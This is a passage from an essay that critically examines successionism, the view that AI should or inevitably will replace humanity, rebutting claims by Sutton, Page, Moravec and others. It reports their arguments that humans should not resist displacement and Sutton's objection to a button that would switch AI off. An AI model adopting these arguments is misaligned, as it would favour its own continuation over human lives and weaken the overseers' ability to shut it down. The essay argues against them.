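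The best-known successionist is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it, though the machines may "displace us from existence". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when a journalist asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Leithauser (1989) took the title *No Loyalty to DNA* from a similar remark by Moravec. But hardly anyone loves other people for their DNA, and a murder would be no less bad if the murderer kept a sample of the victim's DNA.

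People often attribute a similar view to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and calling Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. This is other people's memory of a conversation, so it is a poor guide to what Page thinks now. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) takes successionists seriously enough to call for a "new humanism" before they win.

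### Whether a natural sequence is a good one

One argument for successionism is that machines are the next stage in a process that has already produced microbes, animals and people. People have misread such sequences before. Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes how the American geologist James Dwight Dana, while studying crustaceans, noticed that crabs had evolved larger heads. In 1852 he named this tendency "cephalization", and he came to believe that all animal life was heading towards bigger brains. He later announced an "Era of Mind", with humans in charge. Darwin called the theory "madness". Successionists differ from Dana in placing machines, rather than humans, at the top.

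New species don't usually replace old ones in evolution either. Kevin Kelly points out on his blog, The Technium, that most new species live alongside old ones, and that most extinctions have causes other than displacement by a new species.

Even if the sequence were real, it would not show that the next stage was good. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. That was natural, and people were right to change it. Evolution doesn't work for anyone's benefit. Forest trees, for example, use a lot of energy to grow tall trunks because each would otherwise stand in its neighbours' shade. If they had all stayed short, they would have got the same light using much less energy.

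A precedent can still help to show how likely succession is. If a large asteroid had wiped out the dominant animals once every 100 million years, we could put the chance of another such impact in the next century at about one in a million. We would have no reason to welcome it, though mammals benefited from the last one, and more cases would only improve the estimate. The conclusion that a succession would be good also requires a claim about what is good, such as that suffering is bad or that people have a right to live. With that claim in place, precedents become useful again, because the fate of gorillas or horses suggests how successors might treat those who came before.

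Sutton's view that succession is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist it. If resistance could change nothing, there would be little need to advise against it. He could reply that resistance would only make the transition more violent, but that would mean people have some influence over how the transition goes, and perhaps over whether it happens.

### Whether greater minds matter more

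Another argument starts from the common belief that a human life matters more than a mouse's because a human has a richer mind. If so, an AI with a far richer mind would matter more than a human. Butler's letter contains an early version of this argument, in which machines never feel jealousy, greed or guilt and people look up to them as better beings.

The argument assumes that a more intelligent mind is also a conscious one. Moynihan describes a 1912 novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which a vast organism of people and machines takes control of the world but experiences nothing. If something like that replaced people, however intelligent it was, nobody would be left to enjoy the result. Researchers don't know whether any current AI is conscious.

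If future AIs are conscious and happy, a successionist might add up everyone's wellbeing, human and AI, and choose the outcome with the larger total. Suppose all the available resources could support 1,000 units of AI wellbeing, while leaving 1% of them for people would give 990 units of AI wellbeing and 1 of human wellbeing. Replacing people would give a total of 1,000 instead of 991, so following this method would mean killing all humans for a gain of less than 1%. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the method.

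A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* notes that a successionist could simply prefer a world of wise and compassionate AIs, without wanting to maximise anything. But they would then need to explain why everyone else should share that preference. Value may depend on who is valuing. Music matters to beings that can enjoy it, and an AI might fill the galaxy with something it prized but no human could see the point of. If no neutral scale ranks what humans value against what the AI values, people aren't mistaken to prefer a future with people in it.

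Page's reported charge of speciesism has some merit. If an AI could suffer, ignoring its suffering because it ran on silicon would be prejudice. But this is a reason to give AIs moral consideration, and it doesn't follow that humans should lose theirs.

### Whether AIs are our children

Sutton, Moravec, Lovelock and Loeb all compare AIs to children. Moravec told Platt that robots would be "a continuation of us", and that their arrival would no more mean extinction than the birth of a new generation does. This is the most appealing of the arguments, because most parents are glad that their children will outlive them.

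Calling AIs humanity's descendants doesn't settle what they would owe to people who are still alive, or what the people who build AI owe to everyone else. Children usually replace their parents by outliving them, and being descendants wouldn't excuse them if they killed their parents to get the house. A couple who have a child don't put their neighbours' lives at risk, whereas a company that built a successor would be choosing for billions of people who had never agreed to it. Moravec's answer was that people would choose for themselves, by buying first a cleaning robot and then better and better models, but buying a cleaning robot is not agreeing to human extinction.

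Machine successors might not stay similar to humans. Moravec expected robots to keep many human values because people would program the first ones. But he also expected machines in space to redesign themselves repeatedly, with the surviving designs determined by Darwinian selection. After enough redesigns, they might have no more in common with us than we have with the first bacteria.

Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. They would not, because a child is a person and even a very badly behaved one can't destroy humanity. But once children grow up, society does restrain those who threaten other people's lives. If AIs turned out to be persons too, switching one off might be a serious wrong, which would be a good reason not to build one that people might have to switch off to save their own lives.
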